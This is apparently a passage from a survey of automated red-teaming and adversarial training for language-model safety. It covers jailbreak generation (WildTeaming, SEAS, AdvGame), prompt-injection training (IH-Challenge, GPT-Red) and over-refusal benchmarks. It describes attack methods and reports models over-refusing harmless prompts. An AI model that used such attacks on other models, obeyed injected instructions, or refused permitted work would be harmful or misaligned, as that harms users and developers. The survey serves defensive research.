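The researchers compared WildTeaming with PAIR, in which a model repeatedly revises its attack based on the answers of the model it is attacking. Against the open model Vicuna 7B, each method found at least one working attack for 93 to 94 percent of requests. They also measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five different working attacks within 30 tries. Averaged over those five counts, WildTeaming succeeded 88 percent of the time and PAIR 60 percent.

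### WildJailbreak's four parts

The same team used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, the dataset that Gupta and colleagues took their harmful prompts from. It has four parts and contains about 262,000 prompts with answers.

| Part | Prompts | How the researchers made them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 categories of harm |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote harmless prompts with alarming words or sensitive topics |
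| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | A model disguised the plain harmful prompts with two to seven tactics |
| Adversarial harmless | 78,706 | A model applied the same method to the plain harmless prompts |

Each adversarial harmful prompt is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for its plain version. To find out what each part of the data contributes, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on general instructions with different parts added. The table shows selected results in percent, and lower is better in every column.

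| Parts added | Plain harmful requests answered | Human-written jailbreaks that succeeded | Generated jailbreaks that succeeded | Plain harmless prompts refused | Jailbreak-styled harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Both plain parts | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Both adversarial parts | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
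| Both harmful parts | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

Training on plain prompts did little to stop generated jailbreaks, and after training on jailbreaks the model still answered many plain harmful requests. When the training data had no harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Its refusal rate on plain harmless prompts hardly changed, so a developer who tested only plain prompts would have missed the over-refusal.

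The harmless prompts also seem to have made the model safer. When the researchers added adversarial harmless prompts to the adversarial harmful ones in the training data, the success rate of human-written jailbreaks fell from 44 to 16 percent. Human-written jailbreaks are a fairer test than generated ones, which come from the same process as the training data. The success rate probably fell because a model trained only on harmful jailbreaks can learn to recognise their style, which doesn't help against jailbreaks written in a different style. When harmless prompts share that style, the model has to learn to tell them apart by what they ask for.

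### Repeating the attack: MART and SEAS

In *MART*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) generated adversarial prompts over repeated rounds rather than in a single pass. They started an attacker and a defender from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and wrote about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand, most of them for training. In each round, the attacker generated new prompts based on earlier ones, and the defender answered them. Two reward models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness.

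In MART, the attacker model was trained on prompts that drew unsafe answers from the defender model. The defender was trained on its own answers that scored well for both safety and helpfulness, so it learned mainly from attacks it had already answered safely.

The harm still fell. The table gives the percentage of answers that the safety reward model rated unsafe.

| Defender | Hand-written test | Anthropic's public test | Attacker's new prompts |
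|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.4 | 26.7 | – |
| Round 1 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 29.7 |
| Round 2 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 31.9 |
| Round 3 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 20.3 |
| Round 4 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 10.2 |

The researchers stopped after the fourth round because the attacker no longer exposed enough failures to supply useful training data. Unsafe answers to the hand-written test had fallen by 85 percent according to the reward model, but by 54 percent, from 17.2 to 8.0 percent of answers, according to human labelers. The same reward model had selected the training answers, so the defender had probably learned in part to produce answers that this model scored highly.

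Two years later, *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used preference training for both the attacker and the defender, starting from Llama 3 8B. In each round, the attacker wrote five prompts from each of 5,000 seeds, and the defender answered each prompt five times, giving 125,000 answers. The defender then trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. SEAS uses prompts that the defender sometimes fails, which MART's selection did not target, but a prompt that the defender fails all five times still yields no pair.

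The researchers tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9 | 16.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| After round 1 | 88.2 | 59.0 | 14.6 | 7.1 |
| After round 2 | 91.3 | 90.6 | 51.5 | 24.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.2 | 97.1 | 92.9 | 74.0 |

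Each new defender resisted the older attackers better, but new attackers were increasingly successful against all the defenders. The final defender gave harmful answers to only 7 percent of a fixed set of test prompts but to 74 percent of the newest attacker's prompts, so a developer who used only the fixed set would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the model still was.

Training in rounds helped. The defender trained over three rounds failed 7 percent of the fixed test, while the original defender trained once on the data from all three rounds failed 26.8 percent. With each round, the defender also wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

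SEAS did much better than MART in the paper's comparison, but the figures for MART are identical to those for supervised fine-tuning on SEAS's own data. The comparison is therefore evidence that preference training works better than supervised fine-tuning in this setting, but weaker evidence about MART as a whole.

### Personas, arbitrary goals and faulty reward models

AutoRed generates adversarial prompts without seed goals. Diao, Mou and colleagues gave the attacker model a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and had it write a harmful request from that person's point of view. To avoid running every prompt on six defender models, they trained a smaller model to predict how many of the six would answer harmfully. The attacker revised prompts with low scores. The researchers then tested the 820 prompts with the top score on two 2024 models that were not among the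 six. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 82 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44 percent.

Most attacker models depend on a judge trained to spot familiar harms like violence and hate. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) aimed to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described in words, including technical ones such as getting a model to leak data. They used a large model to write concrete examples of each goal, ways to disguise it and a rubric for judging success. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker by reinforcement learning. The reward was lowest for malformed output, slightly higher for a well-formed attack that failed and high for a successful attack.

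To check that the attacker had not just learned to satisfy the rubrics, the researchers tested it on goals left out of training and measured success with separate detectors from garak, an open-source testing tool. The trained attacker still outperformed the untrained version.

In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) attack the defender and its reward model together to find harm that the reward model misses. For each adversarial prompt, their attacker also writes one harmful and one safe answer, and the researchers check which one the reward model prefers. They separately check whether the defender answers the prompt harmfully. In the worst case, the defender complies and the reward model prefers the harmful answer.

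The researchers first repair the reward model using the cases that fooled it, then use it to train the defender. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 75 to 95 percent. Wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 7 to 10 percent, or to 19 percent without the examples meant to prevent over-refusal.

Repairing the reward model seems to have helped the defender. It reached 86 percent on HarmBench with the original reward model and 3,000 attacks, and 91 percent with the repaired one and only 2,000 attacks. In a second round of attacks, 4.3 percent of prompts caused failures, down from 63.5 percent in the first. But both rounds used the same fixed lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so the second figure is weak evidence of how the defender would handle other kinds of attacks.

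### Does a successful attack make a good training example?

Developers commonly keep the prompts that succeed and discard the rest. That makes sense only if success means that the defender gave harmful help it should have refused, and that the same mistake is likely to occur elsewhere.

An automatic judge may wrongly count a prompt as a success. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that drew help with cyberattacks, their judge counted every prompt in the final archives as a success against all four defenders. Human experts agreed with the judge on 92 to 94 percent of the prompts for two of the defenders and only 80 percent for the other two. A search makes such errors more common than they would be in a random sample, because it keeps whatever the judge scores highly. Other judges have done better. In a sample that Liang and colleagues checked, three security researchers agreed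 with 96 percent of the judge's "unsafe" labels.

A rewritten prompt may also no longer be harmful, as with most of Redwood's paraphrases. It is harder to tell whether AutoRed's prompts are harmful. When Diao, Mou and colleagues asked models to assess the 820 strongest prompts without answering them, Llama 3 70B rated 16 percent as harmful and GPT-4o rated 70 percent as harmful. The researchers conclude that the prompts hide their intent well. But the figures would be the same if some of the prompts were harmless questions from engineers and pharmacists, and the judge had wrongly flagged the answers.

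Filtering out prompts that look harmless would also remove the best-disguised attacks, so someone who knows the developer's rules has to read a sample to judge how many are actually harmless. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 2,000 AutoRed prompts paired with refusals cut attack success on the hardest set from 70 to 0.4 percent. If many of those prompts were harmless, part of that apparent gain would be over-refusal. The evaluation covered only harmful prompts and general ability, so it can't separate over-refusal from real improvement.

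The attack may also exploit a quirk of one model. Prompts that Rainbow Teaming found against Mistral 7B worked on that model 96 percent of the time but on Llama 2 only 1 percent of the time. Prompts found against Llama 3 worked on Mistral 82 percent of the time. A quirk is still a real failure that the model's developer should fix, but prompts collected against a weak model may be of little use for training a stronger one.

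Fixing a quirk may not make even the attacked model much safer against other attacks. Ge and colleagues added strings of odd characters, found by automatic search, to the end of harmful requests. In the first round, these strings drew more harmful answers than any other method. After one round of training, they had lost much of their effect, but the model's safety against ordinary hand-written attacks had improved only modestly.

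Liang and colleagues came closest to testing the assumption directly. They took 3,000 successful prompts from each of four attack methods, including their own, and trained the same defender on each set in the same way. The resulting models gave safe answers to 81 to 86 percent of HarmBench requests. The rate of wrong refusals on XSTest varied more, from 9 percent with the ARES prompts to 19 percent with those from a method called APRT. All the prompts had succeeded, so the differences must come from something the success rate doesn't measure.

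## Training attacker and defender at the same time

SEAS trained its attacker and defender in turn over three long rounds. Other researchers have shortened the rounds to a few training steps, or even one, so that the defender always trains on attacks written for its current version.

### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

A model trained repeatedly on the same jailbreaks soon refuses nearly all of them. Further training on them then improves it little, even though it still fails on other prompts.

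*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared training against a fixed set of attacks with training against an attacker that keeps changing. Models trained on the fixed set soon gave almost no harmful answers to those attacks. But Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, still gave harmful answers to 51 percent of the test jailbreaks in WildJailbreak after this training, down from 74 percent before it. After training against the changing attacker, the same model gave harmful answers to 27 percent.

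Training against a fixed defender also makes attacks less varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker this way, 86 percent of its attacks used a single tactic. When the defender was learning too, no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent. Once a defender learns to resist a tactic, the attacker is no longer rewarded for it and has to find another.

### One step of the game

Liu and colleagues call their method Self-RedTeam. A single model plays both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The researchers took 26,000 plain prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful and half harmless. The defender answers half of each kind unchanged. The rest go through these steps:

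1. The attacker rewrites the prompt. It disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look alarming.
2. The defender answers the rewrite without seeing the original prompt or the attacker's reasoning.
3. A judge decides whether the rewrite is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Both roles receive rewards based on these labels, and the model learns from both.

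The defender gains or loses an amount h depending on whether its answer is safe, and an amount r depending on whether it was right to refuse.

| Rewritten prompt | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmful | Safe, but not a refusal | h − r | r − h |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −h − r | h + r |
| Harmless | Safe and helpful | h + r | −h − r |
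| Harmless | Refusal | h − r | r − h |

The attacker and defender play a zero-sum game. Training includes harmless prompts because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win every time by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a bonus when its rewrite keeps the original prompt's label (harmful or harmless).

In the second row, a safe alternative that the judge doesn't count as a refusal earns less than a flat refusal. OpenAI's safe-completion training instead rewards a model for offering a safe alternative.

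Self-RedTeam updates both roles in the same step, while other methods freeze one model as the other trains. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this schedule matters. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.8 percent when training switched between attacker and defender every 10 steps and 22.9 percent when it switched at every step, a difference well within the variation between runs.

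The attacker's strength at the start may matter more. If the attacker begins without training of its own, the defender quickly dominates, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Nearly every attack then fails, leaving little to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone before training the two together. Without this step, the attack success rate was 32.1 percent, though it varied widely across the three runs.

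### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for this kind of training. Let x be the attacker's prompt, y the defender's answer and r(x, y) the defender's reward, between −1 and 1. The attacker A tries to make the average reward as low as possible, and the defender D tries to make it as high as possible:

min_A max_D E[r(x, y)].

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender answers every possible prompt safely at such an equilibrium, assuming a harmful answer scores −1, any safe answer scores at least 0 and a plain refusal scores exactly 0.

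The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the equilibrium defender gives a harmful answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent this prompt would reduce the defender's average reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's average reward at equilibrium is also −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

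The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but real models sample their answers. With sampling, the proof shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. If a safe, helpful answer to some prompt earns 1, the defender could give harmful answers to it half the time and still average 0. The guarantee still holds for prompts where the best safe answer is a refusal worth 0, because any chance of a harmful answer would bring the average below 0.

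*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the theorem for guaranteeing safety only in expectation. It uses a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe answer that scores at least 0, and all harmful answers score below 0, then the best answer is always safe. This is true, but the definition assumes most of what is hard to achieve. The defender trains only on the prompts it receives, and nothing in training ensures that it answers all others as well as possible. *MAGIC* acknowledges that finding an exact equilibrium is intractable for a language model, and approximates one by training the two models in turn.

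A model that refuses everything can also satisfy the theorem. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which no safe answer scores better than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything can't score above 0 by answering this attacker differently, and the attacker can't push the defender's score below 0 with any other prompt. The two strategies are therefore an equilibrium, even though the model is useless.

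To rule this out, Liu and colleagues describe a version of the game in which the defender is not allowed to refuse harmless prompts, and state that the same proof applies. The proof needs a small change, because it compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the new rule forbids. Comparing it with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts would work.

Even a repaired theorem doesn't establish whether training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues point out. It also defines safety by the judge's score, so a defender at equilibrium could still give any kind of harmful answer that the judge misses. The theorem is a reason to try this kind of training, but the evidence for using it has to come from experiments.

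### How well Self-RedTeam works

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B in percent. "Chat examples" are ordinary prompts with answers from the original model. The researchers mixed them in to preserve the model's conversational quality. The last column shows how often another model preferred Qwen's answers to GPT-4o's.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Jailbreak-styled harmless prompts refused | Chat win rate |
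|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 21.7 | 0.8 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 12.2 | 1.7 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 21.0 |
| Fixed attacks and chat examples | 50.5 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and chat examples | 37.2 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |

Self-play made the model much safer than training on fixed attacks did, with slightly more over-refusal, but it badly damaged chat quality. The chat examples repaired that damage but worsened the model's WildJailbreak score by 10 percentage points. They also erased self-play's advantage on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that users wrote to make a model adopt an unrestricted persona.

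The full method, with chat examples, also helped against attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66 percent of requests, down from 76 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B was more prone to over-refusal. When it trained without writing private reasoning before its answers, it refused 47 percent of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. The full method reduced this to 6 percent, but it added the chat examples as well as private reasoning, so the reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

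### Rewards that are not exact opposites

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong goal. If the attacker confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the defender has neither helped nor properly declined, so it loses and the attacker wins. But the developer learns nothing about the model's refusals.

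Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for making the defender misjudge whether a prompt is harmful. On a harmful seed, the attacker wins if the defender complies. On a harmless seed, it wins if the defender deflects, meaning it offers safe information on a related topic instead of what the user asked for. A gibberish prompt achieves neither result, so the attacker gets no reward for it.

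Paulus and colleagues also use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks on request can't be a safe defender. Wen and colleagues separate the roles because opposite goals pull a single model's parameters in conflicting directions.

In AdvGame, a judge compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, rather than scoring each answer. The defender learns from these pairs, and the attacker learns in the same way from pairs of attacks. The models that generate the training examples are running averages of recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes.

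The researchers removed some of these features one at a time with Qwen2.5-7B as the defender. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
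| No running averages | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped, but the comparison judge and the running averages helped much more. A developer who copied the two-player game without the judge and the averages might see much smaller gains.

The evidence for changing the attacker's reward is indirect. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and separate scores. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 41.1 percent for Self-RedTeam and 22.3 percent for the AdvGame version, but the two also differ in whether the attacker and defender share a model.

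AdvGame held up well against attacks that adapt to the defender and produce readable text. On Qwen, it lowered the success rate of PAIR, one such attack, from 45.0 to 7.2 percent, while the rate against Self-RedTeam was 37.2 percent. AdvGame did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam (25.3 versus 23.4 percent) against an automatic search for strings of odd characters, which the attacker never produced in training.

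The training made Llama 3.1 8B safer, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks from 1 to 30 percent. Its refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts fell. The same training raised Qwen's refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts only from 0 to 6 percent.

Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one equilibrium if a model could adjust its answers to each prompt independently. That equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety, because the method penalises the defender for moving away from the original model. With a penalty of weight β, the best defender gives each answer with a probability proportional to

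(original probability) × e^(reward/β).

This can make a harmful answer very rare, but not impossible. If β is 0.1 and a refusal earns 1 more than a harmful answer, training cuts the odds of the harmful answer relative to the refusal by a factor of about 22,000. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC also use a penalty of this kind, but their safety theorems leave it out.

### When the attacker narrows or weakens

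Training both models together doesn't reliably keep the attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender was learning to resist them. They tried two methods that encourage a model to vary its choice of tokens. One slightly increased the variety of attacks but was hard to tune, and the other didn't change the attacker's main strategy.

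*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker can also get weaker as it trains. It tested MAGIC's attacker on four models that the attacker had not trained against. An untrained attacker succeeded 33 percent of the time. MAGIC's attacker succeeded 44 percent of the time after 150 training steps, but only 14 percent after 300. A defender that keeps training against such an attacker no longer sees difficult examples.

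The opposite problem is that the defender may forget how to resist old attacks once the attacker stops using them. DACE tries to prevent both problems. It divides attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm by 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for attacks in cells that the attacker has rarely used. The bonus is larger if the attack succeeds.

To train the defender, DACE keeps a pool of past successful attacks and mixes some into each training batch. It counts each attack's successes (s) and failures (f), and estimates the attack's chance of success as (1 + s)/(2 + s + f). It shrinks both counts over time because old results are weak evidence about the current defender. DACE favours attacks that seem likely to succeed, but also retries those whose estimates are uncertain, so one chance refusal doesn't remove an attack from the pool.

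After 300 steps, DACE's attacker succeeded 68 percent of the time against the four unfamiliar models. Late in training, it used 88 percent of the grid's cells, while MAGIC's used 46 percent. These percentages overstate the difference in variety, because many cells contained few attacks. Measured by entropy, DACE's attacks were as varied as attacks spread evenly across 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC.

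DACE's defenders were safer than MAGIC's against all six automated attack methods in the main test, by an average of 4 to 11 percentage points depending on the model. These results are more convincing because GPT-4o judged them, rather than the judge that supplied the training rewards. But all the training attacks were single prompts. When X-Teaming made ten attempts at each harmful request over several turns, at least one succeeded for 79 percent of requests, down from 95 percent for the original model.

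Scores for these methods are hard to compare across papers. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their defender answered about 96 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts when they trained it with an attacker of the same size, while AdvGame's defender answered 81 percent. Almost all of this gap comes from differences in measurement, because the original Qwen model scored 96 percent in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests and 82 percent in Paulus and colleagues' tests.

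### IH-Challenge: an adaptive attacker and a program as judge

OpenAI has used adaptive attackers on a larger scale, mainly for prompt injection, a problem related to refusals. A chat model may receive instructions from its maker, the developer of an app, the user and outside material such as web pages. OpenAI ranks these sources in that order and trains its models to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in lower-ranked text and tries to make the model obey it.

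*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses training tasks with three parts: a high-priority instruction, a blank space for a lower-priority message, and a short Python program that checks the defender's answer. For example, the instruction might be never to reveal a PIN, and the program would check whether the PIN appears in the answer.

The attacker is a model without safety guardrails, and its weights stay fixed throughout training. It proposes a message for the blank space, tests it on the current defender and revises it based on the result. It can keep revising until it runs out of attempts. The defender then gives several answers to the final version, and the program scores them and uses the scores to train the defender. The attacks get harder during training, even though the attacker doesn't change, because it revises each message against a stronger defender.

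Using programs to score answers avoids judge model errors that the defender can learn to exploit, but it limits what the tasks can cover. Guo and colleagues excluded jailbreaks because no simple program can determine objectively whether an answer is harmful.

A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing whenever it sees the word "password". To prevent this, some tasks state that the password is not confidential, and the attacker rewrites a harmless request to look forbidden. Refusing counts as a failure in these tasks. When the researchers left them out, the average score on tests of over-refusal fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent, where higher is better. Helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent, while robustness to conflicting instructions rose only from 94.1 to 95.7 percent.

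The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and its average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. When the high-priority instructions included safety rules, unsafe behaviour on harmful requests also fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. This is encouraging for refusals because the training included no jailbreaks, but the improvement depended on putting the rules in the prompt. The model's win rate against OpenAI's o1 in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66, although its science and mathematics scores hardly changed.

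Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for successful attacks. The attacks succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one. The researchers also trained a new attacker against the finished defender. Its success rate started low but climbed steadily, so the defender still had weaknesses that the frozen attacker had not exposed.

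Guo and colleagues end their paper by asking what would happen if the attacker and defender trained at the same time. They suspect this may need rewards that a program can check, because otherwise both models could drift towards whatever the judge scores highly.

### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

Four months later, OpenAI reported an experiment that did train both sides. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that started as GPT-5.5 and trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. Each training example works as follows:

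1. The program picks a task, a defender, a place to insert an attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't reach. An invalid attack earns no reward.
4. The program inserts a valid attack, and the defender continues its task.
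5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.

Rewarding the defender for completing the task discourages it from resisting every attack by doing nothing. Harmless prompts serve the same purpose in Self-RedTeam.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found that training the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged it to adapt to each one. In one run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others. This shows the attacker tailored its attacks to the defender, though it could still have used a single trick against each one.

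In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared defenders trained against different attackers. Training against a frozen attacker that could test and revise its attacks, much like the one in IH-Challenge, produced less robust defenders than training against an attacker that was also learning. This supports training both sides, at least for instructions planted in a chat.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, the researchers ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded over repeated trials, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and tested it on the stronger half. This is harder than testing on a random sample, because the model had to resist stronger attacks than any in its training data. For other tests, they excluded whole datasets from training, as well as one whole area of use, coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50 percent of the attacks in every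 test, and as many as 89 percent in one.

GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 in another set of scenarios succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. On one class of injections, robustness rose from 5.2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 95.9 percent for GPT-5.6. The models differ in many other ways, so GPT-Red's attacks may not explain the whole improvement.

GPT-Red also trained on some conversations in which the attacker tries to obtain harmful help. No program can check these answers, so a judge uses a written rubric to score how close each one comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or giving a safe alternative.

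Two filters remove attacks that would make poor training examples. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of this kind, and their main results for GPT-5.6 concern prompt injections. Those results may be weak evidence about refusals, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse many of the cyberattack jailbreaks in OpenAI's separate test.

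## Harmless prompts that look harmful

Self-RedTeam and IH-Challenge train the defender on harmless requests that look forbidden as well as on attacks. Developers also collect such prompts without running two models against each other. Some write them by hand, and others have language models rewrite harmful prompts or search for harmless ones that a model refuses.

### A boundary pair by hand

Suppose a developer's rules forbid writing fake customer reviews. A bakery owner might send either of these prompts:

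- "I own a bakery. Write a five-star review from a customer who loved the sourdough."
- "I own a bakery. Write a reply to a five-star review from a customer who loved the sourdough."

The model should refuse to write the review, perhaps offering to draft a note inviting real customers to leave one, but it should simply write the reply.

A small calculation shows why training needs both prompts. In the simplified model from earlier, the refusal probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here, x is the sum of s, for the wording that the prompts share, and either f, for requesting a fake review, or g, for requesting a reply. At the start, s, f and g are all zero, so the model refuses each prompt half the time.

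Training on the harmful prompt alone raises s and f equally. When both reach 2, x is 4 for the fake review, so the model refuses it 98 percent of the time. But x is 2 for the reply, so the model also refuses the reply 88 percent of the time, even though it was never trained on that prompt.

If the developer trains on both prompts, the harmful one raises s by the same amount that the harmless one lowers it, so s stays at zero while f rises and g falls. When f is 4 and g is −4, the model refuses to write the fake review 98 percent of the time and the reply 2 percent of the time. A harmless question about salmon wouldn't keep s at zero, because it contains none of the shared wording and so doesn't change s.

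With only this pair, the model might learn to answer anything that contains the word "reply". A second pair can prevent this by swapping the words. In the harmful prompt, the owner asks the model to pose as another happy customer and reply to a review. In the harmless one, a customer who bought bread that morning asks for help writing a five-star review. With both pairs, neither "reply" nor "review" predicts the label, so the model has to learn to decide based on whether the text would present an invented opinion as real.

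### Why refusals spill over

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to describe the same effect in real models. The gradient of a training example lists how much a small change in each model parameter would change the model's error on that example. A training step moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient.

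Let h be the average gradient of the harmful examples in a step. For a harmless prompt outside that step, let r be the gradient for a refusal and a the gradient for a helpful answer. A small step of size η on the harmful examples then changes log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer) by about

η (r − a) · h.

The harmless prompt therefore moves towards refusal whenever h points more in the direction of r than of a. Chen and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 2 7B for harmless prompts that look harmful. They also found that the gradients of harmful examples are similar, so their effects add up, while the gradients of harmless examples vary more. One likely reason for the similarity is that refusals are repetitive.

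Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the role of repetition by changing only the refusals. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful prompts. The model answered 39 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts when each training refusal opened with a stock sentence and then gave a reason, and 71 percent when they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reason. Without the stock sentence, the model still answered at most 6 percent of harmful prompts on each of two tests. Both runs used the same harmful training prompts, so the stock sentence must have caused much of the over-refusal.

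Training on a small number of harmless prompts that look harmful can reduce over-refusal. Chen and colleagues trained on 200 harmful prompts, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. The share of prompts that Llama 2 7B answered rose from 26 to 66 percent on a hard test of over-refusal, and from 72 to 88 percent on CoCoNot, a test that supplied none of the training examples. Its safety scores fell by at most 2 percentage points.

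After training on the same data, however, Gemma 7B answered 58 percent of the hard test's prompts, down from 62 percent. The researchers then removed the part of each look-alike's gradient that lay along the main refusal directions and trained the model to keep its internal vectors for harmful and look-alike prompts apart. With both changes, Gemma answered 70 percent and Llama 77 percent.

### XSTest and OR-Bench: writing and rewriting

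*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a prompt can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others apply a violent verb to a harmless target, as in gutting a fish, or mention violence in a video game. The paper also includes 200 harmful contrasts, made by editing these prompts as little as possible, for instance by changing the target of "kill" from a Python process to a person.

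With Meta's default system prompt at the time, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38 percent of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22 percent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts about violence in harmless contexts. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14 percent, so training caused only part of the problem. GPT-4 fully refused 6 percent, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

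XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its harmless prompts, as Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench*. They set out to produce harder prompts automatically and in much larger numbers:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories.
2. Mixtral rewrites each one as five harmless prompts that a model might still refuse.
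3. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge each rewrite, and the majority decides.
4. If the majority calls a rewrite harmful, a model without safety training answers it. The rewrite goes back into the collection if the judges find the answer harmless.

Mixtral's early rewrites either moved the crime into a film or added a word like "legal" to an otherwise unchanged request. The researchers banned both tricks and gave Mixtral five good examples to follow, which made the rewrites more varied. The final collection has 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models refused.

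The researchers checked the judges against expert labels. The judges passed 96 percent of the harmless prompts but also 16 percent of the harmful ones. If a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, 16 harmful prompts would pass for every 864 harmless ones, so about 1.8 percent of the collection would be harmful.

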